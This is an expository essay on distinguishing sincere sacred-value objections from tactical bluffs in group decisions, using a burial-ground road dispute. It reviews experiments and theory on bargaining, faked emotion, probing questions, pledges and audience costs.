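The option to leave nearly eliminated imitation of obstinate opponents when people knew what such opponents would demand. Without computers, few people made extreme demands, and the option to leave made no difference. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people imitate obstinacy only when they share an idea of what it looks like. If they are right, tactical claims should be most common where everyone knows what an unshakeable objection sounds like, as in a community with a long history of disputes over burial grounds.

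The option to leave did not make the pairs better off overall. People often walked away from offers worth more than a third, apparently because they disliked unequal deals. In sessions with computers, pairs of people who could walk away lost an average of about 11 percent of the sum, not significantly different from the loss when they could not. In the games that ended in agreement, they lost 2 percent.

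In further sessions without the option to leave, the researchers told people after each game whether their opponent had been a human or a computer. This exposed the imitators, but the share of people demanding 70 percent changed by less than one percentage point. The opponents were anonymous strangers, however, and someone who falsely invokes a sacred value in front of neighbours has more reason to fear exposure.

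A second route could give the road's supporters an outside option. Suppose a river route would harm nobody and be worth 2 to them in total. They would pay at most 5 for the objector's consent. If the river route were worth 3, they would pay at most 4, and an ordinary objector would have nothing to gain by bluffing for money. A sincere objector would lose nothing, because the supporters would leave the burial ground alone. A good alternative therefore reduces the reward for a bluff without making it easier to override a conviction. It can also keep the group from reaching a deal, as walkouts did in the experiment and strong outside options did in Tenbrunsel and colleagues' study.

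### Unanimous consent in large groups

According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and pay one another will reach the outcome with the largest total gain. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that this fails for yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's consent, when each person alone knows what the decision is worth to them and these values are independent of one another. As the group grows, the probability that it approves a worthwhile project approaches zero, even if nobody holds a sacred value. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the project is worthwhile in total.

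Pesendorfer (1998) shows why in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, which analyses the case of a polluting plant. Suppose each neighbour is equally likely to suffer a harm of 1 or none, and only the neighbour knows which. The plant earns 0.7 per neighbour, more than the average harm of 0.5, so in a large town it is almost certainly worth running. Every neighbour has a veto, and any payments to neighbours must come out of the plant's earnings.

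With two neighbours, the plant earns 1.4 when it runs, and it should run unless both would suffer. A neighbour who would suffer is harmed only when the other would not suffer, which is half the time, and so needs an average payment of 0.5. A neighbour who would not suffer could collect the same 0.5 by lying, so must receive 0.5 for telling the truth. The payments total 1 on average. The plant runs three-quarters of the time, so it earns 1.05 on average, just enough to cover them.

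With three neighbours, the same calculation gives payments of 2.25 and earnings of about 1.84, so the plant can no longer run every time it should. In a large town, one person's report hardly affects whether the plant runs, so anyone can claim to suffer and expect a payment of about 1. Everyone therefore has to receive about 1, but the plant earns only 0.7 per person. It can afford to run only when unusually few people report harm, which becomes less likely as the town grows.

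Pesendorfer objects to the assumption that the values are independent. If scientists discover that a chemical damages the ozone layer, for example, many people will become more worried about it at the same time. A government can then check each person's report against everyone else's. He shows that when values are correlated, even a large group can run the plant whenever it is worth running.

His solution pays people who report harm only if everyone reports it. Suppose there are 100 neighbours, and every number of sufferers from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Someone who would suffer then thinks there is about a 2 percent chance that all the others would too, while someone who would not suffer puts that chance at about 0.02 percent. Paying each person about 25 if all 100 report harm would compensate the real sufferers on average. The same offer would be worth only about 0.005 on average to someone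 who lied while everyone else was honest, so little money is needed to keep people honest.

This scheme has serious practical problems. When all 100 people report harm, the plant does not run, so the money goes to people the plant has not harmed. Those who live beside a running plant get nothing, and would have to regard a small chance of a large payment as fair compensation. The neighbours could also agree to report harm and collect the money. Pesendorfer balances the budget only on average, and he acknowledges that the government may face very large gains and losses. If the budget must balance every time, he shows only that the plant still has some chance of running when the group is large.

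Comparing reports is more useful than the payments. If a burial ground is sacred to one family, it is probably sacred to related families too, so a group can learn something by asking them separately. The group should not treat a lone claim as false, though, because one person can sincerely hold a conviction that the rest of the family has given up.

### Exaggerated anger

Bargainers can also exaggerate their feelings. *Communication of anger versus disappointment in bargaining* (van Dijk, van Beest and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment by Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho in which people received an unfairly small share of some money and rated their anger from 0 to 100. They then learned that they would bargain with the person who had treated them unfairly, and that this person would see a second rating of the same anger before making a final offer. Their second ratings were higher.

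Anger was the only feeling they could report. Van Dijk and colleagues offered 39 students 20 chips out of 100 and let them report disappointment as well. On average, the students reported disappointment of about 60 in private and 74 in the message to their opponent, while their reported anger stayed at just under 40. Disappointment can make an opponent feel guilty without seeming hostile. A group that watches only for exaggerated outrage may therefore miss exaggerated claims of deep hurt, which are more common.

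The effect of anger also seems to depend on the power to refuse. In an earlier experiment that van Dijk and colleagues describe, people who expressed anger got low offers when their refusal would hardly reduce what the other side received. A veto makes anger more threatening, because the angry person can block the whole deal.

Faking anger can backfire even for someone with that power. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, compared faked anger, felt anger and no emotion. Both face to face and over video, people trusted the other side less and demanded more when it faked anger than when it showed no emotion. Felt anger had the opposite effect, because it made the negotiator seem tough. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool* describes the video test as a car sale in which participants, as sellers, asked the highest price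 from a buyer who faked anger and the lowest from one who felt it. The researchers also concluded that people are less satisfied after dealing with someone who fakes anger and less interested in negotiating with them again.

Faking anger can do damage that lasts beyond the deal. Across four studies, *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports that false anger brought little immediate benefit and a considerable, persistent disadvantage. It set off a cycle of reactions that produced real anger and reduced trust on both sides. Representatives who must keep working together after the road is settled therefore have a reason not to fake outrage, though a bluffer who makes a sacred claim calmly may avoid these effects.

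These penalties depend on the other side noticing the act. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations*, the actor in the video who seemed truly angry had prepared by remembering an event that had once made him angry. His anger was real but had nothing to do with the car, and it still won him a better price. An objector still furious about an old insult could be just as convincing about a burial ground.

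## Asking questions that show how firm a value is

It is hard to tell from an objector's manner whether they are sincere, so a group may learn more by asking what the objection covers and under what conditions it would no longer apply. Suppose the fifth representative says that nothing could justify a road through the burial ground. An interviewer can ask four questions in turn.

| Question | In the burial-ground case |
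|---|---|
| Can you think of any benefit that would justify this? | Moving some graves to build a flood wall that would save a village |
| Would a smaller or less likely harm be acceptable? | A road over a corner with no known graves, where there is a slight chance of disturbing one |
| What if this conflicts with something else you would never give up? | The only other route would destroy a shrine |
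| What happens if nobody agrees? | A court might let the builders clear the whole site |

The interviewer should first make sure that the objector understands the proposal, because people also refuse choices that confuse them. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) used 22 scenarios to separate choices that people find taboo from those they find merely difficult or confusing. Starting with benefits other than money is also wise, because an offer of money can itself cause anger.

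### Inviting counterexamples

Baron and Leshner tried the first question in several experiments. In Experiment 1, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as felling an old forest or laying water pipes that contain lead. The students said whether each action was acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or never acceptable. They gave the second, absolute answer 57 percent of the time. Leshner then asked them to try to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. They found counterexamples for about half of their absolute answers, but changed only about 10 percent of those answers.

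The students' answers varied widely by subject. Only 28 percent ruled out eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins, and 79 percent of those who did could think of an exception. Ninety percent ruled out dumping trash in a river, and only 40 percent of them could think of an exception. An interviewer therefore can't conclude much if one person thinks of an exception to a claim about dolphins and another can't think of one to a claim about a river.

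Students who found an exception to a rule may still have called it absolute partly because they had only two answers to choose from. In Experiment 2, 50 people could pick one or more answers from a longer list. They said 38 percent of the time that they could not imagine any acceptable case, and 28 percent of the time that the action was unacceptable as a general rule, with exceptions "if we are sure enough". An interviewer who offers only "never" and "sometimes" may wrongly count people with the second view as absolutists.

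Experiment 3 combined the longer list with a request for counterexamples. People who found one gave up their absolute answer 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who found none. But the overall share of absolute answers fell only from 57 to 54 percent, partly because people became stricter about some actions they weren't asked to reconsider.

Experiment 4 had a better comparison, because some people had to look for counterexamples for only four of the eight actions. The share of their answers that were absolute fell from 48 to 34 percent on those four and barely changed on the others. Thinking hard about one claim did not make people think harder about the rest, so an interviewer has to ask about each claim separately. Of the 51 absolute answers that people reconsidered across the experiment, they gave up 17, kept 16 despite finding a counterexample, and found no counterexample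 for the other 18. Most of the counterexamples traded like for like, such as losing some species to save more, though Baron and Leshner caution that earlier questions about such trades may have suggested the idea.

The objector should supply the counterexample, because an interviewer may choose one that doesn't really conflict with the claim. Baron and Leshner cite an American survey in which 89 percent of people supported free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29 percent would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because someone may believe in free speech without believing that it includes a right to be on television.

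### Shrinking the harm

Anyone who takes an absolute claim literally should refuse even a tiny risk of the harm. When people say they would never trade life for money, a common reply is that they would cross a street, and risk being hit by a car, to collect $1,000.

In Experiment 6, 49 people imagined that they were US officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several wild species, and the benefits ranged from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For some combinations of harm and benefit, people said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then. But in many of these cases, they approved it when the risk was small enough. These results are for benefits that were certain to occur.

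| Chance of the harm | Approval after an absolute claim | Approval without an absolute claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

The absolute claims were still informative, because at every level of risk people approved the wheat at most about half as often when they had made one as when they had not.

These people may have treated one chance in ten million as zero, which would make them inconsistent about probability and not about their values. To check this, Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm in Experiment 7. Someone who says that no benefit could justify a dolphin's painful death should not care whether the number of deaths is 1 or 125. But the amount affected people's answers about as much when they had made an absolute claim as when they had not. When the risk was one in ten million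 of a single occurrence, people who had made such a claim still accepted it more than half the time.

The order of the questions also mattered. People who judged particular risks first accepted 36 percent of those that violated their absolute values, while people who stated their values first accepted 18 percent. Baron and Leshner find the difference hard to interpret, but suggest that the second group was trying to be consistent. If so, an interviewer should ask about particular cases before inviting anyone to say "never". In a real dispute, the objector has usually already made the absolute claim in public, so it is too late to ask in that order.

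### Setting one sacred value against another

Leshner also asked the students in Experiment 1 what they would do if two of their absolute values conflicted. The answers revealed little, since most said either that human life must come first or that they would choose whatever did the least damage.

In Experiment 5, which used more specific conflicts, 52 people imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief in Africa or the protection of endangered species. When both programmes involved absolute values, people said 66 percent of the time that it would not be immoral to cut either one. They usually chose one to cut or took something from both, much as they did with ordinary values. But in 23 percent of these conflicts they said that such choices could always be avoided, about twice as often as for ordinary values. An interviewer therefore needs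 a real conflict, because an objector can dismiss an invented one. For the road, the interviewer might show on a map that the alternative route runs through the shrine.

These people were weighing two of their own values against each other. Someone who can choose between a burial ground and a shrine may still refuse to weigh the burial ground against a stranger's sacred value or a shorter drive.

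### Asking what happens without an agreement

Tenbrunsel and colleagues tested how the consequences of deadlock affect people who are thinking about sacred values. They had 212 graduate business students negotiate in pairs over logging on tribal land. In each pair, one student represented a lumber company that had bought the right to harvest four groves, and the other represented a Dakota tribe that held the land sacred. Before the talks, some students wrote a passionate statement of their principles and of any issue they considered critical, while the others outlined their approach. Pairs who could not agree would go to court, where each side believed it had either a 25 percent or a 75 percent chance of losing.

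When both sides had the better chance in court, 21 percent of the pairs who had written about their principles reached deadlock, compared with 4 percent of the others. When they had the worse chance, the figures were 0 and 8 percent, which was not a significant difference. Each group had roughly 25 pairs, so the main result is based on about five deadlocks in one group and one in the other.

Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that people may treat an issue as sacred only when they have a strong alternative to a deal, which would make the issue pseudo-sacred. But the numbers in the exercise also fit another explanation. A 75 percent chance of losing all four groves means losing three on average, while a 25 percent chance means losing one. A deal that gives up two groves would save one on average in the first case and lose one more in the second. A negotiator who cared only about the trees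 would accept the deal when the tribe's case was weak and refuse it when the case was strong. Tenbrunsel and colleagues acknowledge that a weak alternative may threaten a sacred value more than a concession would.

The interviewer should ask separately how a deadlock would affect the burial ground and how it would affect the objector. An objector who gives way because a court might let the builders clear the whole site may be protecting the graves as well as they can. Giving way to avoid a legal bill is better evidence that the issue is pseudo-sacred.

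The students were also playing assigned roles. Those with more environmental views played the tribe, but they had not grown up on the land and would not have to live with the result. In the simplest case, their scoring sheet took away 800 points for each grove and added 400 for each educational facility the company sponsored, so two facilities made up for a grove. Tenbrunsel and colleagues expect deadlocks to be more common in real disputes. They also can't tell whose alternative mattered, because both sides in a pair always had strong alternatives or both had weak ones.

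A good alternative may discourage bluffing. In the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, people were less likely to imitate stubborn opponents when either side could walk away. If both results hold in real disputes, strong alternatives make sincere people firmer and bluffs less common. A firm refusal would then be better evidence of conviction when the sides have strong alternatives than when neither does.

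### Evidence that people mean what they say

If absolute answers were mostly posturing, the people who gave them should be unusually tolerant of exaggeration. Lim and Baron tested this in 1996 by asking students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries, and whether it was all right to exaggerate one's opposition to each action in public. Of the students' answers about the actions, 54.5 percent were absolute. On average, exaggeration was acceptable to 50 percent of those whose opposition to an action was absolute and 43 percent of those whose opposition was less strict. But for nine of the 20 actions, the less strict opponents were more likely to accept it. Lim and Baron conclude that posturing is not the only source of absolute answers, and note that Baron and Spranca had reached the same conclusion from other kinds of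 analysis.

The question was whether exaggeration is acceptable, not whether the students were exaggerating. Still, half of the absolute opponents approved of it. Lim and Baron suggest that people who feel morally obliged to stop something may worry less about persuading others fairly. An objector could therefore be sincere about the burial ground and still exaggerate the number of graves.

People give up nothing when they answer a questionnaire, so Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people real money to contradict their answers. The 43 adults in the study chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs, which ranged from preferring Coke or Pepsi to being willing or unwilling to kill an innocent person. For each choice, they could then name a price from $1 to $100 for signing a document that said the opposite, or refuse to sell. A dice roll set the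 offer, and anyone whose price was below it sold for the amount offered. The price affected whether people sold but not how much they received, so nobody could gain by misstating it.

On average, participants put 58.6 percent of their answers up for sale. Most of the time they either asked for $1 or refused to sell. When 28 of them repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96.4 percent of the statements they had refused to sell, and were less consistent about the rest. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* also reports that sacred values among supporters of an Al Qaeda associate were stable after six months. This stability makes it unlikely that people were answering on a whim, though someone who was bluffing could be just as consistent if they remembered their earlier answers.

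Berns and colleagues also scanned the brains of 32 participants as they first read the statements. Regions associated with judging right and wrong and with recalling rules were more active when participants read statements they later refused to sell. The participants did not yet know about the sale, so they had no reason to pretend to be principled. This is good evidence that many people store such values as rules, but it is based on group averages and doesn't let an interviewer test a particular objector.

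The refusals are weaker evidence of firm values than they seem, because the final payment was an average over all the statements, so refusing to sell one cost less than a dollar on average. Signing a statement also didn't commit anyone to do anything. Participants put more statements up for sale than they had said they would when the offer was hypothetical, although the hypothetical question was sometimes more demanding. For example, one version was whether they would take money to disavow their belief in God for the rest of their lives.

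Ryan (2014), in *No Compromise*, asked a national sample of Americans about cuts to Social Security, the public pension programme, and offered them money that would also benefit a group on the other side of the issue. They could take $4 and have the group receive $5, choose smaller sums for both, or choose nothing for either. Among people whose payment would benefit the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative group, 65.4 percent chose nothing. When the group was the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which opposes cuts, 44 percent did.

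People were more likely to refuse the money if they saw the issue as a matter of right and wrong, which Ryan calls moral conviction. This link was only borderline significant after he controlled for how extreme their positions were, how important the issue was to them and how much it affected them personally. Extremity was a stronger predictor than moral conviction, while importance and personal relevance predicted little. Refusing $4 is a small sacrifice, and some people may have refused mainly because they disliked the group.

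*Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2019) reports a similar pattern in three experiments in which people bargained over political policies for real payoffs. People with more extreme positions bargained harder, as did people with stronger moral convictions. Personal relevance was not linked to tougher bargaining, and importance had inconsistent effects. An interviewer will therefore probably learn more by asking "Is this a matter of right and wrong to you?" than "How important is this to you?" Hard bargaining also isn't a reliable sign of bluffing, since people with real convictions bargain hard too.

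People in general also lie less than their interests would suggest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* combines data from 90 experimental studies and attributes this mainly to a wish to be honest and a wish to be seen as honest. But *Preferences for Truthfulness* (Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, 2013) rejects the idea that everyone is either an "economic" type who cares only about consequences or an "ethical" type who cares only about acting rightly. So an objector's reputation for honesty in other matters is helpful but not decisive.

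### Why giving way does not prove a lie

Someone who admits an exception when questioned may not have thought of it before. Baron and Leshner compare this to agreeing that all apples are red without thinking of green ones. They call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". They think that even people who make "nonnegotiable demands" in negotiations, where everyone expects some exaggeration, may sometimes be honest at first and still give way when questioned.

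People may also not know that an issue is only pseudo-sacred to them. The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management* notes that our resolve on such issues can waver "whether or not we realize it". The objector may find out only when the interviewer describes the court case. Past behaviour doesn't settle whether a value is real either. Baron and Leshner point out that people who care about endangered species buy products that harm those species, and that the guilt they feel when they notice is a sign that the value is real.

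A concession also leaves most of the value intact. An objector who would move graves to save a village has not agreed to move them to shorten a journey, and may still require a very large benefit before moving them. The group now knows that the claim is narrower than it sounded and can look for a plan that respects it, perhaps by running the road only through the corner that has no graves.

### How claimants can learn the right answers

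Once people know that the group defers to those who hold firm, a bluffer can easily prepare the right answers: no benefit would be enough, no risk is small enough, the conflict with the shrine can be avoided, and the objector would rather go to court. The bluffer gives up nothing by saying these things, whether the interviewer is a person or an AI system.

Nobody in these experiments questioned known bluffers, so the rate at which bluffers give way is a guess. Suppose 100 people make absolute claims and half are sincere. Suppose also that 30 percent of the sincere people give way on at least one question, as do 60 percent of unprepared bluffers and 10 percent of bluffers who have learned the answers.

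| | Sincere people who hold firm | Bluffers who hold firm | Chance that someone who holds firm is sincere | Chance that someone who gives way is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared bluffers | 35 | 20 | 64% | 33% |
| Prepared bluffers | 35 | 45 | 44% | 75% |

If bluffers have prepared for the questions, most people who admit exceptions are sincere, so a group that defers only to people who hold firm would reward bluffers and penalise candid people. Even when bluffers are unprepared, someone who gives way has a one in three chance of being sincere. That is too high to justify building the road in the earlier example, where the group set the net harm of overriding a conviction at 27 and should build only if the chance was below one in ten.

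Surprise helps somewhat. Berns and colleagues explained the sale only just before it began, to stop people from planning their answers. A public body could probably do this once, but word would spread, and objectors can fairly ask to know in advance how the body will judge them. It could also vary the cases and ask for details, such as which graves matter most and what rites would be needed to move them. But people who know the burial ground well can answer such questions even if they don't hold it sacred, and those who do may refuse to discuss moving the graves at all.

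## Judging pledges and other acts that make retreat costly

People can learn which answers an interviewer is looking for, and they lose nothing by giving them. An objector might instead do something that makes it harder to back down later, such as swearing before the whole community never to accept the road. The group then has good reason to expect a fight, but it may still be wrong about the objector's motive.

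### Giving up the power to concede

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If he says it is worth only $16,000 to him, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. He can truthfully say that he won't pay more, and a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

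Schelling separates lying about facts, such as one's income, from making a tactical decision not to budge. The second does not quite fit the usual idea of a bluff, because if a seller gives in to a buyer who really had made up his mind, it is hard to say that the seller was fooled.

Bets of this kind are rare, and a public pledge is a more common way to get the same effect. Schelling describes union officials who persuade their members that any wage below $2 would be a failure. If management then offers $1.60, the officials can't accept it without risking their own positions. A pledge like this usually has to rest on a principle, because nobody would believe in an unshakeable commitment to $2.07½ when $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. This may be why a tactical objector would call the ground sacred instead of naming a price.

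A mandate takes the decision away from the negotiator. The house buyer might send an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months. In the road dispute, a community assembly could instruct its representative to vote no and not meet until after the deadline. The representative may privately favour the road, so the group learns little by questioning them. It should find out what the assembly wants and whether the assembly can be reconvened.

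Burning a bridge means destroying the alternative to standing firm. A driver on a narrow road who speeds up until he can't stop forces the other driver to yield. Similarly, the objector's community might give away the only land to which it could move the graves. This makes conceding worse in itself, so it works even if nobody would criticise the objector for conceding. It also increases the real harm of building the road, and the group can't ignore that harm even if the motive was tactical.

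None of these acts is enough to show why the person did it. Schelling says an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

### A vow that makes a refusal real

Suppose the fifth representative has an ordinary objection. If the group insists on the road, the representative would lose 4 by conceding and 6 by fighting it in court, allowing for legal costs and the chance of winning, and so would concede. But if the representative had publicly vowed to fight, conceding would also bring an audience cost, the penalty a person suffers from supporters or the public for backing down from a public stand.

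| | Loss from conceding | Loss from fighting | What the objector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vow | 4 | 6 | Concedes |
| Vow with an audience cost of 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 | Concedes |
| Vow with an audience cost of 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 | Fights |

An audience cost of 3 makes the refusal real, but the burial ground matters no more to the objector than before. The vow is also a gamble, because the objector loses nothing instead of 4 if the supporters drop the road, but loses 6 if they go ahead. It is worth making if the chance that they give way is more than one in three.

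Someone to whom the burial ground is sacred would have fought without any vow, but might make the same vow a bluffer would make, in order to be believed. The vow is therefore good evidence of what the objector will do, but weak evidence of why. The reason may not matter to a group that only wants to avoid a lawsuit, but it matters to one that wants to spare people from violating their deepest convictions. That group must also decide whether a bluffer who can no longer retreat counts as sincere.

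### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis in which each of two leaders can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Observable military strength has no direct effect once the crisis begins, because the leaders have already taken it into account.

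In the road dispute, suppose the audience cost grows by 0.5 for each week that the quarrel is in the newspapers. After four weeks, the objector loses 4 + 2 = 6 by conceding, the same as by fighting, and after that prefers to fight. Meanwhile, the supporters may be making promises to their own voters. Both sides can then end up in court, though neither would have gone in the first week, which is a reason to settle early or in private.

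In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Tying hands means creating a penalty that one will suffer only for failing to follow through, like the penalty for breaking a vow. Sinking costs means paying in advance whatever happens, as a government does when it mobilises troops. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. They also never bluff with either signal, and Fearon calls it a puzzle that the reasoning that prevents bluffing in the model does not always prevent it in practice.

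Sunk costs can be better evidence of how much someone values the burial ground. Suppose objectors have to spend 5 of their own money on a survey of the graves before the vote, and the group drops the road if they do. An ordinary objector wouldn't spend 5 to avoid a loss of 4, so only someone who would lose more than 5 would pay. The test fails if the group might offer money for consent. An ordinary objector who spent 5 and then received 7 for allowing the road would lose 2 overall instead of 4, so they would have a reason to pay too. A rich objector may also find it easier to spend 5 than a poor one with a much stronger conviction.

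### When both sides commit

If both sides can bind themselves, they may do so at the same time. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where a signed offer is final. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and if their offers are incompatible, there is no sale. The objector's assembly and the supporters' party could deadlock in the same way if both issued binding instructions on the same evening.

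People may take this risk because they expect some commitments to fail. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 and would split it evenly without vows. Each can vow to accept no less than 70, but each vow has a 30 percent chance of holding. If only one holds, that side gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both hold, neither side gets anything.

Two sides are dividing 100, and each can make a vow that has a 30 percent chance of holding. If only one vow holds, that side gets 70 and the other gets 30. If neither holds, each gets 50, and if both hold, each gets nothing. When the opponent has vowed, a side averages 49 if its own vow holds (70 with probability 0.7, otherwise nothing) and 44 if it makes no vow (50 with probability 0.7, otherwise 30). Vowing is therefore better, as it is when the opponent has not vowed. Both sides vow, and 9 percent of the time they lose the whole 100. If vows held more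 than 40 percent of the time, a side that expected its opponent to vow would do better not to, because deadlock would be too likely.

Vincent Crawford reached this result in a more general model in 1982. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) reports that in Crawford's model, both sides make aggressive and incompatible commitments when those commitments are unlikely enough to succeed.

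Miettinen and Vanberg extend the idea to larger groups. In each round, every member can vow to reject any share below some minimum, and each vow holds with a known probability. A vow may fail because events undermine the reasons behind it. For example, a government might tie its position in climate talks to emissions per person, then have to reconsider when new measurements come out. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division, and that member's vow lapses. If the proposal fails, the group tries again.

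With three members and a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone demands so much that a deal is possible only if at least one of the other two vows fails. If the sum loses a tenth of its value each round, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that a vow holds | Share each member demands | Chance that a round ends in deadlock | Average value each member receives |
|---|---|---|---|
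| 50% | 42% | 25% | 32.3% of the original sum |
| 80% | 49% | 64% | 28.3% of the original sum |

If the group agreed without delay, each member would receive a third on average. Members could avoid delay by making vows moderate enough to allow a deal even if every vow holds. But each member would then be tempted to ask for more, hoping that someone else's vow will fail. In a group of three, this temptation is weak enough to resist only if vows hold at least half the time. In a group of five, like the representatives deciding on the road, vows would have to hold about 79 percent of the time.

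If the group doesn't need every member's agreement, the delay disappears, because proposers leave out anyone who demands too much. This is an argument against vetoes, but Miettinen and Vanberg deliberately ignore the harm a majority does to the people it overrides.

### Do audiences punish retreat?

A vow's power to discourage retreat depends on supporters who punish broken promises. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) gave the first direct evidence that they do. In experiments of this kind, some people read about a president who threatens another country and then backs down, while others read about a president who stays out from the start. The difference in approval between the two groups is the audience cost. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions.

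Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that this does not show whether the threats are credible. If voters punish a leader more for going to war than for backing down, the leader still has a political reason to back down. He therefore used two large survey experiments to measure approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Similarly, an audience cost of 1 would not make the vow in the example credible, because it is smaller than the extra cost of fighting.

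The comparison also combines two penalties. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for making a threat at all, which they call a belligerence cost. They conclude that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on who the leader's supporters are.

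Only the penalty for inconsistency gives someone a reason to stand firm. Suppose neighbours think less of the objector by 2 for making such an angry vow and by a further 1 for breaking it. An objector who backs down loses 3 more than someone who never made a vow, as in the original example, but 2 of that is lost even if the objector stands firm. After the vow, the objector loses 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 by conceding and 6 + 2 = 8 by fighting, and so concedes.

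Later experiments disagree about how much consistency matters. *Backing Out or Backing In* reports that a president loses support both for abandoning a threat and for joining a conflict after promising to stay out, though more for abandoning a threat. If people objected only to weakness or only to aggression, they would not punish both. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions whether concern for the nation's reputation explains the penalty. One of the researchers explains in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) that people care more about whether a leader seems competent. On this view, earlier research overestimates audience costs. If the objector's neighbours think the same way, they might forgive a broken vow that led to a good settlement.

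These results all come from people reacting to stories about presidents. They show that people dislike some retreats, but they don't measure how much a representative would suffer for retreating in a small community where everyone knows the graves and the families.

### The missing evidence from real crises

Historians and political scientists have had trouble finding audience costs outside surveys. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945, including the Suez and Cuban missile crises, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague. The Eisenhower administration, for instance, promised to answer aggression at places and by means of its own choosing. The paper found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The encyclopedia article *Audience cost* describes a similar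 study by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, which found no evidence of audience costs in a dozen great-power crises.

In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat. This makes it hard to separate anger at a broken promise from anger at a weak policy. Likewise, a community that already hates the road may turn on a representative who accepts it, whether or not the representative had vowed to oppose it. The community's anger is a real obstacle to concession, but the vow adds little to it.

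*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues more broadly that Schelling misrepresented what happened in Cuba and Vietnam, two of the cases he used to support his approach.

Defenders of the theory reply that historians would almost never see large audience costs, because a leader who expected severe punishment for backing down would not back down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, mention that some researchers therefore call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. They tried to estimate each country's audience costs indirectly, by fitting a model of repeated disputes to the behaviour of real countries. In their results, higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it expects to stand firm and make its opponent back down. This is a reasonable answer to the historians, but the estimates depend on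 countries behaving as the model assumes. We would also expect to see no punished leaders if audience costs were small and leaders avoided empty threats simply because such threats are bad policy, as Snyder and Borghard believe.

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues that states mostly avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough that a member can stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. He argues that leaders who want to be believed are more likely to sink costs, meaning they spend resources up front, which leaves them free to back down. Fearon's model suggests that leaders would rather tie their hands than sink costs.

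Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war, and accepts that people will bind themselves more readily when flexibility matters less. Losing a lawsuit over a road is much less serious than being drawn into a nuclear war, so objectors may be more willing than governments to bind themselves. Although the historical evidence is a good reason to read a pledge closely, it therefore gives only weak support for assuming that the pledge is empty.

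### Checking a pledge

The objector usually knows better than the group whether backing down would harm them. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) models bargainers who privately know whether they can back down, and who choose their demands knowing that others will draw conclusions from them. When inflexible bargainers are rare, almost any result is possible, including a delay of any length. In some equilibria, inflexible bargainers ask for less than flexible ones do, because two inflexible bargainers with incompatible demands both get nothing. In others, both kinds make the same demands. The size of a demand is therefore an unreliable sign of whether someone can back down, so the group should examine the pledge itself.

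The group can start by asking who would punish a retreat, and whether those people want the objector to keep fighting. In Casler and Clark's surveys for *Trade Rage* (2021), Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay the tariffs. Neighbours who would have to help pay for a lawsuit might also welcome a retreat. But the group should not assume that loyal supporters will forgive anything. *Is There a Trump Effect* reports that voters of both parties imposed equal audience costs (disapproval for backing down from a threat) on President Trump.

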